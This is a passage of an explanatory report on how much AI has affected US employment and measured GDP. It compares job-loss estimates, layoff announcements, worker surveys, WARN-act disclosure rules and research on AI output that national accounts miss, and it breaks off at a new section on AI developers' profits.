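Goldman Sachs looked for a slowdown in particular industries rather than across the whole economy. In 2025 its economists named marketing consulting, graphic design, office administration and call centres as industries where employment growth had fallen below trend amid reports of savings from AI. In June 2026 they estimated the drag across the affected industries at 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, it would total 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of all US jobs.

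The estimate is believable partly because it is small and concentrated in work that language models do well. If call centres lose a tenth of their staff while other service industries grow, that is better evidence of AI's effect than a shortfall spread across all office work. But this comparison still uses industry trends as a baseline, and graphic design and call centres had other problems, including competition from cheaper workers abroad.

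Revisions can hide an effect of this size even within one industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Professional and Business Services* (2026) put October employment at 22.604 million. A month later, the BLS lowered that figure by about 30,000, equal to nearly three months of Goldman's estimated drag.

### How all of these findings can be true

The studies cover different groups of people, measure different outcomes and use different baselines. If Goldman's figure of 11,000 jobs a month had applied since April 2023, employers would now have about 470,000 fewer jobs. That assumption probably exaggerates the early effect. The table shows how such a loss would appear in each study's results, and repeats the calculation for the full 1.5 million. The calculations assume that employers left posts unfilled, that everyone affected searched for three months, and that all the jobs were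 in the most exposed quarter.

| Study | Outcome and comparison | If 470,000 jobs are missing | If 1.5 million are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | Occupational mix, compared with earlier technologies | Up to 0.3 points on the index | Up to 0.9 points |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Unemployment, exposed and unexposed workers | 0.08 points | 0.25 points |
| Hyman and colleagues | Benefit claims in California, by exposure | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |
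| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours in Denmark, users and non-users | Nothing | Nothing |
| Burning Glass and RAISE US | White-collar jobs, compared with the 2005–19 path | About a third of the gap | The whole gap |

An effect of the size Goldman estimates fits every result. It could also fit the payroll study of 22- to 25-year-olds if most of the unfilled posts were entry-level, because even a few hundred thousand jobs are a large share of that age group's employment.

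The last column is more surprising because even if AI had caused the entire shortfall, unemployment among exposed workers would have risen by only a quarter of the smallest increase Massenkoff and McCrory could detect. Yale's index would have moved by about the amount by which it actually exceeded its path in the internet years. These results are strong evidence that AI hasn't caused mass unemployment, but only weak evidence that it hasn't led employers to leave 1.5 million posts unfilled.

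Timing is a better argument against blaming AI for most of the shortfall. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that employment in these industries peaked in April 2023, when few businesses used generative AI, and had fallen 2% by this June. Nearly all of that fall came before November 2025. Over the following year, the share of businesses using AI rose from about 17% to 25%, yet employment in the three industries barely changed, and professional and business services grew. If AI were the main cause, the losses should have accelerated. Information and finance kept shrinking, but this is more consistent with the limited drag Goldman describes than with a general collapse in demand for office workers.

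## Do layoff announcements and worker surveys count AI job losses correctly?

Studies of the whole economy estimate AI's effect by comparing industries or groups of workers. Asking the employers who cut jobs and the workers who lost them is more direct, but the two groups give very different answers, and neither answer is a count of the workers AI has displaced. Employers have blamed AI for about 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, while a survey of workers implies that nearly 5 million people have lost a job to it.

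### How employers come to name AI

Counts of AI job losses usually come from companies' announcements of job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up US employers' announcements every month and sorts them by the reason each employer gives. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that this tally is not an independent measure of what caused the cuts.

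Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, according to the CFi.CN news brief *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That brought the AI-attributed total since 2023, when Challenger began tracking AI as a separate reason, to 214,218. A similar count by Goldman Sachs reached 208,000 for May 2023 to October 2026, according to Lichtenberg, compared with about 193,000 in Challenger's count up to October. The two counts roughly agree, but both rely on companies' own explanations, so their agreement is not evidence that those explanations are right.

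The number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI went from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and then almost 21,000 in November. These swings probably have more to do with the timing of a few large announcements than with changes in how AI was used at work.

Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%. Other cuts halved, largely because government had made so many in 2025, and this accounts for more than half of the rise in AI's share. If other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would be about 11%.

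An announcement is also only a plan, which the company may later abandon or carry out by not replacing people who leave. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If a company announces 4,000 cuts over four years, all 4,000 can enter the tally at once, although its payroll will shrink by about 80 jobs a month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) notes that new unemployment claims fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969, just as Challenger reported a 71% monthly rise in announced cuts.

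Many job cuts also have several causes. Suppose an insurer cuts 1,000 jobs, 300 because software now processes the claims and 700 because it is losing customers. A tally that records one reason per plan would count 1,000 AI job cuts if the insurer described the whole plan as an AI reorganisation, and none if it cited market conditions, when the correct figure is 300.

### What workers report

In *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, Dixon (2026) describes a survey he commissioned from the polling company YouGov. Between 30 July and 4 August 2026, YouGov asked 1,250 employed US adults whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, for example because AI had automated their tasks. About 3% said yes, 95% said no, and the rest weren't sure. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% reported a promotion related to AI.

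For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error on a share of 3% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1250}} \approx 0.009$$

or about one percentage point. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), a blog essay, applies this to the 163.2 million people employed in September. Three per cent is 4.9 million people, with a range from about 3.4 million to 6.5 million. The central figure is more than 20 times Goldman's count, and even the bottom of the range is 16 times as high. The real uncertainty is larger than the formula implies, because YouGov's respondents volunteered for its panel.

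Mistaken answers are a bigger worry than the margin of error. Three per cent of the 1,250 respondents is about 38 people, and each respondent represents roughly 130,000 workers, so two wrong answers would add more to the national estimate than Goldman's entire count. If only 208,000 workers had really lost a job to AI, the survey should have found one or two of them, and about 36 mistaken answers would account for the rest. That is plausible because, when an event is rare, far more people can wrongly say yes than wrongly say no.

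Even careful answers can be wrong because, as Dixon says, workers find it hard to know whether AI was to blame for a job change. SmarterArticles cites a Gallup survey from February 2026 in which only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the primary reason. It also cites a commercial poll of 1,000 laid-off workers in which 53% believed that automation or AI had contributed, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. The questions differ, since something can contribute to a layoff without being the main cause, but the results suggest that many people suspect AI without confirmation from their employer.

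Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may be more likely to blame it for an ordinary layoff. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average US worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. In Britain, 4% of workers believe they have already lost work to AI, according to Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI cost them job*. This is close to the US result above, but both figures measure what workers believe.

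### Why the two totals are so far apart

US employers made about 69 million layoffs and discharges between January 2023 and July 2026, if the current rate of about 1.6 million a month held throughout. The table compares the estimates with this total. The middle row assumes that Gallup's 1% applies to the whole period.

| Source | Who judges the cause | AI job losses | Share of all layoffs and discharges |
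|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Employers, in public announcements | 208,000 | 0.3% |
| Gallup | Laid-off workers, naming the primary reason | About 700,000 | 1% |
| YouGov | Workers who now have a job | About 4.9 million | 7% |

Layoff announcements cover only a small share of all layoffs. Challenger counted 692,510 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, about 4% of the layoffs and discharges that employers would make in that time at the current rate. A marketing agency that lets three copywriters go doesn't usually announce it. If AI had caused the same share of unannounced layoffs as of announced ones, it would have caused about 3.6 million layoffs and discharges this year. That figure is surely far too high, because the unannounced layoffs include waiters and builders, whom AI is unlikely to have replaced, but it shows how much the tallies could miss.

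The YouGov survey included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still out of work. If a tenth of the 6.9 million unemployed people had lost their last job to AI, they would add about 700,000 to the total. People who had retired early or stopped looking for work after losing a job to AI would add more. The survey also counts people who soon found other work, such as a designer who lost a job in 2023 and found a better one a month later.

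Neither source covers vacancies that employers never filled. The true number of AI layoffs probably lies between the two totals, because companies announce few of their layoffs and a few dozen mistaken answers can easily inflate the survey total. These data can't narrow the range much further.

### Reasons to blame AI, and reasons not to

A company with falling sales may have a reason to attribute job cuts to AI, because doing so can make it look efficient rather than weak. 24/7 Wall St. tells shareholders that AI is becoming "a margin lever" at older companies, meaning a way to raise profits. This suggests that some investors welcome AI-related job cuts, but it is weak evidence that companies misstate the reasons for their cuts.

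Other evidence also suggests that companies use AI to explain ordinary cost cutting. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data show no mass replacement of workers. According to the same article, if a company cannot name the work AI will change, its plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting. Companies also overestimate what AI will let them cut. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later.

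Some companies cut jobs to pay for AI, which is different from replacing workers with AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that companies were moving the money for jobs to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, mentions layoffs at Oracle that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees while it invests more in AI data centres. If no machine takes over those employees' tasks, their layoffs result from AI spending rather than automation.

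Other companies may keep quiet about replacing people with AI because, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes, saying so can damage a firm's reputation. Broady and colleagues also mention that H&M announced 181 layoffs at a Chicago customer service centre in February without specifically citing AI. Customer service is an obvious candidate for automation, but an outsider can't tell whether the centre closed because of AI or for another reason.

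### What mandatory disclosure has produced

Before large layoffs, US employers must file notices under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a box for employers to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it are then asked to name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

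By the end of January 2026, more than 160 companies had filed layoff notices in New York, and none had ticked the box for automation, which includes AI. Nationally, employers attributed about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. If the same share of New York's filers had done so, about eight would have ticked the box. The expected number may be lower because a few large companies account for many of the cuts attributed to AI. But the box also covers older kinds of automation, so zero is surprisingly low. Some employers probably disclose less to a state agency than others do in public.

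Legal caution is a plausible explanation, though nobody has tested it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says employers need clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, so even lawyers seem unsure whether employers have to answer. An employer in doubt can leave the box empty and avoid questions from staff and reporters.

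The notices also miss many layoffs. New York's rules, as Gutstein and Uddin describe them, generally require a notice if a layoff affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 if they make up at least a third of the staff at a site. An office of 1,000 could therefore lay off 200 people without meeting either test.

Other states are trying stricter rules. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026 and requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. California's governor signed a similar law, SB 951, on 30 September. Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027 and requires the state to publish quarterly summaries. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, the law leaves the existing size thresholds and penalties unchanged. Before the bill passed, a California State Assembly committee proposed covering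 layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or automation. That wording would help when layoffs have several causes, but employers would still have to decide what "substantial" meant.

New York's legislature has gone further and passed a bill that would require companies with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects on their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

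No federal law requires employers to report AI-related job losses. The main proposal is the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced that November. Listed companies and federal agencies would have to report layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled posts related to AI, and the BLS would publish the results, according to the National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Congressman Steven Horsford and two colleagues introduced a House version in June 2026. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a separate Senate bill tracked by Congress Docket, would make disclosure voluntary. All three bills went to committee, have not reached a vote, and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

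### Employment in the occupations AI can do

Broady and colleagues look at how many people work in each occupation instead of relying on stated reasons for job losses. They use scores that Tomlinson and colleagues built from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, which measure how successfully AI can help with or perform an occupation's activities. They track BLS employment and pay figures from 2019 to 2024 for about 70 occupations with the highest or lowest scores.

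Employment in the high-scoring occupations grew by 4% over the period, to 8.62 million, while employment in the low-scoring ones fell by about 1%. Average pay rose by more than a fifth in both groups. The paper concludes that exposure to AI does not automatically lead to job losses.

Starting the comparison in 2019 matters a great deal because the pandemic hit the low-scoring occupations harder. From 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, to 2024, employment grew by nearly 6% in those occupations and by about 2% in the high-scoring group. Employment in the high-scoring group fell slightly in the final year. Some of the difference in growth is recovery from the pandemic, but the 2022–2024 figures are less reassuring about AI than the five-year totals.

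The paper also sorts the occupations by an older set of scores, from 2017, for the risk of automation by computers and robots. Average employment fell by 3% in high-risk occupations and by 6% in moderate-risk ones, which seems backwards. But the averages give every occupation equal weight, however few people work in it. The number of people employed as models, a high-risk occupation on these scores, rose by 131%. Without models, the high-risk average would also have fallen by about 6%.

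Individual occupations changed much more. The number of telemarketers fell by 51%, switchboard operators by 47% and proofreaders by 33%, while the number of technical writers, whose work AI can also do, rose by 9%. These figures include jobs that employers cut without announcing a layoff or giving a reason. They don't show how much of the change was due to generative AI rather than older software or a fall in demand for phone calls.

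## Why might AI produce more without raising measured GDP?

Counts of jobs and layoffs don't measure what machines produce. GDP measures output whether people or machines make it, but it values most output at the price buyers pay. AI can do some work for a small fraction of what a person costs. If the price falls along with the cost, the same work adds much less to GDP, or nothing.

### One service at three prices

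Suppose households pay a small American firm $150,000 a year to draw up wills and other legal documents. The firm pays $100,000 of this to the staff who draft the documents. The other $50,000 covers the remaining staff and the owner's income, and the firm buys nothing from other businesses. It then replaces the drafting staff with an AI service from an American supplier, which produces the same documents for $2,000 a year.

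| | Before AI | Price holds | Competition cuts the price | Clients use a free chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients pay | $150,000 | $150,000 | $52,000 | $0 |
| Drafting staff earn | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| AI supplier earns | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Left for other staff and the owner | $50,000 | $148,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Contribution to nominal GDP | $150,000 | $150,000 | $52,000 | $0 |

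If the price stays the same, nominal GDP (GDP before adjusting for inflation) doesn't change. The firm's profit rises by $98,000, all of which used to be wages, though the AI developer might capture some of it by charging more. Output per hour also rises, so automation would show up in productivity and in the split of income between wages and profit, but not in GDP.

If rival firms adopt the same AI, competition may push the price down to $52,000, just enough to cover the AI and the firm's other costs. The service's contribution to nominal GDP falls by 65%, although clients receive exactly the same documents. Real GDP should not fall, but that depends on the *deflator*, the price index that statisticians use to turn spending into a quantity of output:

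$$\text{real output} = \frac{\text{nominal spending}}{\text{price index}}$$

If the price index drops from 1 to 0.347, measured real output correctly stays at $150,000. If statisticians miss the price cut and leave the index at 1, real output appears to fall by 65%. If they estimate the price from lawyers' pay, and that pay rises by 3%, real output appears to fall by 66%.

If clients use a free chatbot instead, the whole $150,000 drops out of GDP. Under the usual rules, a better price index can't fix this, because there is no sale to adjust.

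The wider economy may recover some of the loss. Clients who save $98,000 will probably spend it on something else, and the former drafting staff may find jobs supplying it. If both happen, nominal GDP returns to $150,000. The country would then be producing goods and services worth $248,000 at the old prices, but statisticians who missed the price cut would record no growth.

### "Dark output"

In *AI Dark Output*, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis uses the title phrase for valuable AI work that official statistics miss or distort. Some of this work replaces paid human work. The rest is new work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as a literature review before every interview, which becomes worthwhile once the cost of a review falls from $2,000 to $2. SemiAnalysis expects new work to become the larger part.

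Statisticians can make larger errors when a price falls quickly. In SemiAnalysis's illustration, the price of a basic will falls from $400 to $150 over thirty years, or about 3% a year, and then to $0.50 in a single year. A price index that misses the slow decline is slightly wrong each year, but if it misses the sudden fall, almost all of the product's output is left out of real GDP.

But one of SemiAnalysis's examples is misleading. A company stops buying a $10,000 human resources service and does the work itself with $10 of AI, which supposedly lowers GDP by $9,990. The service was an *intermediate input*, something a firm buys and uses up in making its product, so its price was already included in the price of that product. If the company's sales don't change, the human resources supplier loses $10,000 of value added, the company gains $9,990 and the AI supplier gains $10. GDP stays the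 same unless the company cuts its prices.

A lost sale directly lowers GDP only if it was to a final buyer, such as a household. Businesses buy much of the work that language models do well, such as bookkeeping and contract review, so losing those business sales would not directly lower GDP.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that current AI could substantially augment or automate tasks that cost about $1.5 trillion in labour, or about 4.5% of US GDP. It describes this as exposed labour, not missing output. If AI did all of that work at no cost, every saving reached households as lower prices, and statisticians missed every price cut, they would understate real GDP by about 4.5%. Spread over a decade, that is less than half a percentage point of growth a year. New work and better AI would increase the error, but mismeasuring today's exposed tasks could not hide explosive economic growth.

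### Where AI drops out of the accounts

The legal firm had one clear product, a known price and a supplier in the same country. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) explains why statisticians often have none of these to work with.

Most AI that firms buy is an intermediate input, and statistical agencies don't collect regular figures on it. Surveys ask whether a firm uses AI but rarely how much it spends, and they lump AI purchases together with other software. The accounting treatment can also depend on the contract, so two firms could get the same help from AI and affect GDP differently. New Space Economy, summarising a 2025 paper by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives the example of a telecoms company that commissions an AI customer service application, which is an investment and counts towards GDP. A short subscription to an AI code generator is an intermediate input, which doesn't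 count separately.

Free services are not counted in household consumption. In May 2025, about 15.5 million, or roughly 4%, of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users had a standard paid subscription. Statisticians could value free use at what it costs to provide, at the price of the paid version, or at what people say they would accept to give it up. These methods could produce very different totals, because a chatbot answer that costs a cent to generate may save someone a $200 consultation.

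AI can also change how a firm works without changing what it buys or sells. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the arrival of steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system that connected them. Today, Walmart and Target use AI to forecast demand, and Qantas uses it to plan routes that burn less fuel. These savings show up in total factor productivity, which can rise without anyone knowing that AI was the cause.

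Improvements in quality are even harder to measure. Statisticians are supposed to count a better product as more output. They can do this reasonably well for cars, whose features they can list, but it is much harder for medical diagnoses. If AI helps a hospital catch more disease at the same cost, a measure based on spending won't count the improvement. Software may already have this problem. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If a $20 subscription goes up to $25 because it includes a useful assistant, and the price index treats the whole increase as inflation, real output won't include the improvement.

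National accounts often value public services by the cost of their inputs. Under this method, if a benefits office replaced $100,000 of staff with $2,000 of AI and processed the same claims, its measured output would fall by $98,000.

Cross-border supply complicates the accounts further. A British law firm might use an American model running in an Irish data centre. Its AI subscription is an import, which reduces British GDP, and statisticians have to divide the payment between the United States and Ireland. If British clients switch to a free American chatbot, the law firm loses their fees and no new British revenue replaces them.

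Coyle and Poquiz conclude that measured output could fall even while people become better off. They cite Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura's term for this, *output-saving technical change*. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that she doesn't need an appointment, she gets what she wanted without a consultation that would have counted towards GDP. Coyle and Poquiz expect the effect to be clearest in the short run, because total output may eventually rise as the economy adjusts.

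### The productivity J-curve

Some gains would count in GDP but take years to arrive. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips after firms adopt a major technology and rises later.

Suppose a company has 100 employees and produces $10 million of output a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to $9 million while hours stay the same, and measured productivity falls by 10%. That fall exaggerates the decline, because the ten are building a better-organised company, which is valuable but which national accounts generally don't count as output. Two years later everyone is back at their usual work, and the new methods raise output to $12 million. Measured productivity is now a third higher than at the low point, which exaggerates the improvement because the low point left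 out the value of the redesign work.

There are good reasons to expect such a delay with AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) treat generative AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, as electricity did. Firms usually have to reorganise before such a technology pays off. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, applies the J-curve to AI and notes that some of the costs are already visible, because investment in data centres has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips.

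*AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, thinks firms are at three different stages with AI. Some have hired people to explore AI without producing more, so their productivity has fallen. Most don't yet use AI on a serious scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

Economists disagree about whether the upward part has begun. In February, Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that firms were moving into a "harvest phase". In the Yicai article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculates that the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, and that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

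Economists would expect weak productivity both early in the J-curve and from a technology that doesn't help much. To tell the two apart, they would need to know how much staff time firms are putting into reorganisation.

The history of computers suggests that some of AI's gains may not appear in GDP until statistics improve. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, count about 13 years between Solow's remark about computers and a consensus that computers had contributed significantly to growth. The gains grew during those years, but BEA also got better at measuring them by changing how it combined quantities of different goods in 1996 and beginning to treat software as an investment in 1999.

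### Full automation and GDP growth

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that GDP might not grow explosively even if robots could make everything, including more robots, because of how economists define real growth. Trammell still finds the argument for explosive growth powerful. In that argument, if each robot can build A new robots a year, and a fraction s of robot output goes into building them, the number of robots grows at a rate of s × A.

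Leaving aside investment, trade and government, real GDP growth is an average of the growth in each product's quantity, weighted by its share of spending:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i g_i$$

Here σ is a product's share of spending, not the elasticity of substitution, and g is the growth in its quantity. If AI doubles the supply of a product every year but people spend only 1% of their money on it, the product adds one percentage point to growth. As the product gets cheaper, its share of spending may fall further.

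Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows by only 1% a year. People already have plenty of food, so they gradually spend a larger share of their income on music. When quartets reach 20% of spending, GDP grows by 4.2% a year. At 80% it grows by 1.8%, and the growth rate eventually approaches 1%. People have all the food they would have had anyway, and music as well, but GDP growth is lower than if nobody had invented string quartets.

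This resembles the Baumol effect, but it doesn't depend on tasks that machines can't do. Growth could be slow even if robots made every product, as long as people kept moving on to new products whose supply grew slowly. Trammell suggests two reasons why that supply might grow slowly. Having more products spreads researchers more thinly, and producers learn by making things, so they may improve slowly while they are making only a few units.

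People don't all want the same things, and they divide their spending differently as they get richer, so real GDP is not a consistent measure of how well off they are. It can even depend on the order in which inventions arrive. Better data would not solve this, although Trammell thinks surveys could in principle fix the measurement problems posed by free services and home cooking.

Trammell accepts that richer countries and later decades usually have both higher GDP and better lives. But he argues that countries' GDP figures are poor evidence about which of two possible technological futures would be better, because countries at any one time have much the same products available to them.

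His median guess is that growth peaks at about ten times its current rate, which would be very hard to miss. He thinks growth millions of times faster than today's is possible, because some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and robots might eventually do better. But he also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, holds GDP back before growth has risen tenfold. The argument is a better reason not to infer from ordinary GDP growth that automation hasn't happened than it is to expect ordinary growth.

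### How fast is AI output growing?

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to measure AI output directly. They work through the following steps:

1. They start with estimates of how much electricity US AI data centres use. From each type of chip's power consumption and its share of the total, they calculate how many hours the chips worked.
2. They multiply those hours by what it costs to rent each chip, which gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. Figures on global chip sales provide a rough check.
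3. They assume that half of the computing goes to inference, which means running models for users, and half to training and research. Little data exists on the actual split.
4. They track the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance. The price per unit of text fell by about 97% a year, but answers also became 2.2 times as long each year. The effective price of inference therefore fell by 94% a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much.
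5. For training, they use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds each year.

To get from computing to "AI GDP", they treat the AI sector as an island that trades with the human economy. It sells AI services, invests in new models, and imports electricity and human labour. For 2025 they count $110 billion of training and $164 billion of services. For the services figure, they assume that companies charge 1.5 times what their computing costs. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour leaves about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

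| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing output, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Nominal AI GDP | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| Real AI GDP, in 2023 dollars | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31.2 trillion |

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% a year, and real AI GDP by about 2,600%. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) identify better algorithms as the largest reason for the real growth, ahead of new data centres and more efficient chips.

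The estimate of real growth in inference output depends heavily on the deflator. Spending on inference grew by 142% in 2025 while the price fell by 94%, so output grew almost 39-fold. If the price had fallen by 30%, which Korinek and McKelvey say official statisticians would consider exceptional even for semiconductors, output would have grown about 3.5-fold.

The last row of the table also shows why real AI GDP can't measure value. It implies that AI production in 2025 was worth $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, about as much as the rest of the US economy. Nobody would have paid anything like that. People use far more AI because it is cheap, and much of the extra use is worth little to them. The Conversable Economist blog similarly argues that beyond some level of speed and power, further improvements may matter less and less to users.

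Korinek and McKelvey accept that benchmark gains may not translate into economic value, and note that people use powerful models for simple tasks. They calculate that US real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI had passed directly into final products. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that current mismeasurement is large enough to change the headline figures materially. Korinek works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research in other roles. The estimates are most useful as evidence that AI production is growing fast, and as a starting point for a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures published alongside GDP.

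### Evidence from the official accounts

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels, who work at BEA, looked for its effects indirectly. They compared industries in the top quarter for AI use in 2022 with all other private industries, before and after the start of that year. Their data end in 2023.

Total factor productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2.1 percentage points a year faster than earlier trends would predict. Output did not grow significantly faster, but these industries used less labour and bought fewer services from other firms. This is consistent with AI letting firms produce the same amount with less, as in the legal firm example.

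But AI is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Only 5.2% of companies used AI in 2022, including those that had only tested it, and ChatGPT wasn't released until that November. Even if AI users had produced a quarter of the output in these industries, their productivity would have had to grow more than 8 points a year faster to account for the result. When Highfill and Samuels instead chose the industries that used AI most in 2018, the productivity gain shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

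*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) applies the same method to prices. In AI-intensive industries, prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than elsewhere, and labour's share of costs fell more. That looks like the case in which competition cuts the legal firm's price, and it suggests that official indexes record at least some price differences.

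The result adds less than it seems to, because in these accounts an industry's price growth equals its input cost growth minus its total factor productivity growth. An industry with unusually fast productivity growth will therefore tend to have slow price growth. The comparison group also includes farming, mining and construction, and the period covers the 2022 surge in energy and materials prices. The two papers are better evidence of where AI's effects would appear in the accounts than of how large those effects have been. Highfill and Samuels call for data on what each industry spends on AI, and for price indexes that hold AI's quality constant.

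### Hidden gains or small ones?

When productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, some economists suspected that statisticians were missing the value of smartphones and free websites. Korinek and McKelvey cite two studies of this idea, by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf in 2016 and by Syverson in 2017. Both found that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown. The pattern across countries also did not fit the theory.

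The current gap may exist simply because AI hasn't yet raised output by much. In the national tracker of workers' AI use described earlier, AI was saving 2.2% of all work hours by May 2026. Even if workers had used every saved hour productively and statisticians had missed all the extra output, real output would be only about 2% higher than recorded, not counting output from AI systems that work without an employee.

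In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US firms and found that measured productivity gains from AI were smaller than the gains executives perceived. The gains seem to come more from innovation and higher demand than from cutting costs. The gap between perceived and measured gains could be due to poor measurement of quality or to optimism about an expensive new tool. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), thinks it is too early to know AI's effect on productivity.

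Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds that the data-centre boom has had only a modest effect on US output. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but this extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because the United States imports about three quarters of what it buys. Statisticians count an imported server as investment, then subtract the same amount as an import. The rise in AI-related share prices also encourages people to spend more, which brings the total effect to about 0.6%.

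O'Trakoun (2026), in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*, cites a much larger estimate from a St. Louis Fed study, in which AI-related investment added 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. The two estimates measure different things. A category of spending can contribute a lot to growth while imports and higher interest rates offset much of its effect on total output, and Furman's simulation includes those offsets. Furman's estimate may be somewhat too low, since he warns in *What If* that the Fed's model can understate the effects of economic changes.

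Both figures concern the cost of building AI, not what people produce with it. Furman thinks AI has also raised productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he guessed that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019.

Small gains are the better explanation for now. Some output probably is missing from GDP, but the evidence can be explained without assuming that the amount is large. Korinek and McKelvey disagree with the sceptics mainly about the future. Better computer chips and free websites still needed people's time and attention to be useful, which limited how much value statisticians could miss. AI may replace those people, and then far more paid work could drop out of measured GDP, like the legal firm's documents.

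However, Korinek and McKelvey don't expect the gains to stay out of measured GDP indefinitely. AI developers now compete mostly with one another, so prices collapse as models improve. If AI could do most jobs, its price might depend more on the wages of the people it replaced, and might stop falling so fast. Growth in AI production would then start to raise GDP directly, perhaps suddenly.

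## Would the profits of AI developers show that they were capturing the gains?

Gains that GDP misses might appear in the profits of AI developers, but those profits could stay low even if the gains were large. Most of the gain from a new technology usually goes to other people, and a developer whose models sell very well can report losses for years.

### Who gains when AI replaces paid work

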